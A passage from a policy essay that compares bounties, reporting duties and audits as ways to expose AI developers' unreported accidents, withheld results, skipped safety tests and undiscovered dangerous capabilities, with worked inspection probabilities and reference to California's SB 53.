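The reply is weaker when outsiders search for undiscovered capabilities. If 100 teams compete to find out whether a model can help make a weapon, the successful team learns something dangerous before it reports anything, and sealing the report cannot undo that. The organiser would have to vet the teams and supervise the most sensitive tests, so an open bounty is a poor way to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, though it may suit less dangerous flaws.

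A cleared office can hide a failure as effectively as a company can, so a bounty could move a secret from the developer to the government without the public ever learning of it. A sensible rule would require the office to publish the developer's name, the type of failure and the date within a fixed time, while withholding the method.

### The four test cases compared

The table assumes that the law penalises the failure and that each tool has adequate funding. Many American laws do not yet penalise such failures.

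| | Bounty for insiders | Bounty for outsiders | Reporting duty | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unreported accident | Strong: many staff know, and logs support them | Moderate: victims may have traces but not know whose agent it was | Strong for honest developers, weak for those willing to hide it | Moderate: logs show it, but perhaps a year late |
| (b) Withheld result | Strong if the reward covers a high risk of exposure | Weak: outsiders cannot see what the developer knew | Moderate: it creates a violation, but the developer holds the only copy | Moderate: the auditor may never open the right file |
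| (c) Skipped test | Moderate: staff may not know whether another team ran it | Moderate: published documents sometimes reveal the gap | Weak: few companies report their own omissions | Strong: the auditor asks for each promised result |
| (d) Undiscovered capability | Weak: nobody knows yet, and the employer controls the computers | Strong for released models, weak for internal ones | Weak: there is nothing to report | Moderate if the auditor tests the model, weak if it reads only documents |

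Audits work best for the skipped test because the auditor can work from a list. If a framework promises 40 tests, the auditor asks for 40 sets of results and will notice a missing set even if no employee has. It makes little sense to wait for someone to risk their career to report what a routine check would reveal. A bounty still helps if the company invents the results, since an employee may know that it never ran the test.

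An audit's chance of finding the withheld result depends on who chooses the files. If a developer stores 5,000 test results and an honest auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of finding the one that matters is 2 percent. If the company picks the 100 files, the chance may be zero. A bounty adds most to an audit when it leads an employee to name the file, which makes the search almost certain to succeed.

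The accident is the best case for combining a reporting duty with a bounty for insiders. The duty makes failing to report a violation, and the bounty makes it risky for managers because dozens of people could claim the reward. The duty is also a simple remedy when the developer is just slow or unsure what to disclose. OpenAI voluntarily told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, but did so weeks after discovering it, and a firm deadline might have been enough to make it report sooner.

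Official testing has the clearest advantage when a capability is undiscovered. A government team or an auditor with access to the helpful-only version could look for dangers before release and without a public contest. But testers look mainly for what they expect, so many outsiders might still find something after release that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

### Tips as a guide for inspectors

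Bounties are a poor substitute for a regulator, because most of them need one to investigate the tips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events as one package.

Tips also help inspectors find more broken promises, though inspectors are still needed to confirm the tips. Suppose developers make 200 checkable safety promises and break four of them, and the state can afford to check 20 a year. Inspectors who choose at random would find an average of 0.4 broken promises a year. If a bounty brings in ten tips about different promises, and three are true, inspectors who follow up all ten would find three broken promises. Their other ten inspections would have about a 5 percent chance of finding the fourth.

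A regulator should still reserve some inspections for places nobody has complained about. If it follows only tips, it will never look where the staff have noticed nothing or are too frightened to speak.

Bounties are also useful when a regulator is unwilling to act, as the federal government might be while it negotiates voluntary commitments with the developers it oversees. An award programme could let a tipster take the evidence to a state attorney general, without losing the reward, if the agency has done nothing after six months. This would be a weaker version of a relator's right to continue a case without the government.

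Bounties would add less as inspection improved. If the state could check all 200 promises every year, it would have little reason to pay for tips about missing tests. It could focus rewards on accidents and withheld results, which inspectors working through a list of promises would be less likely to find.
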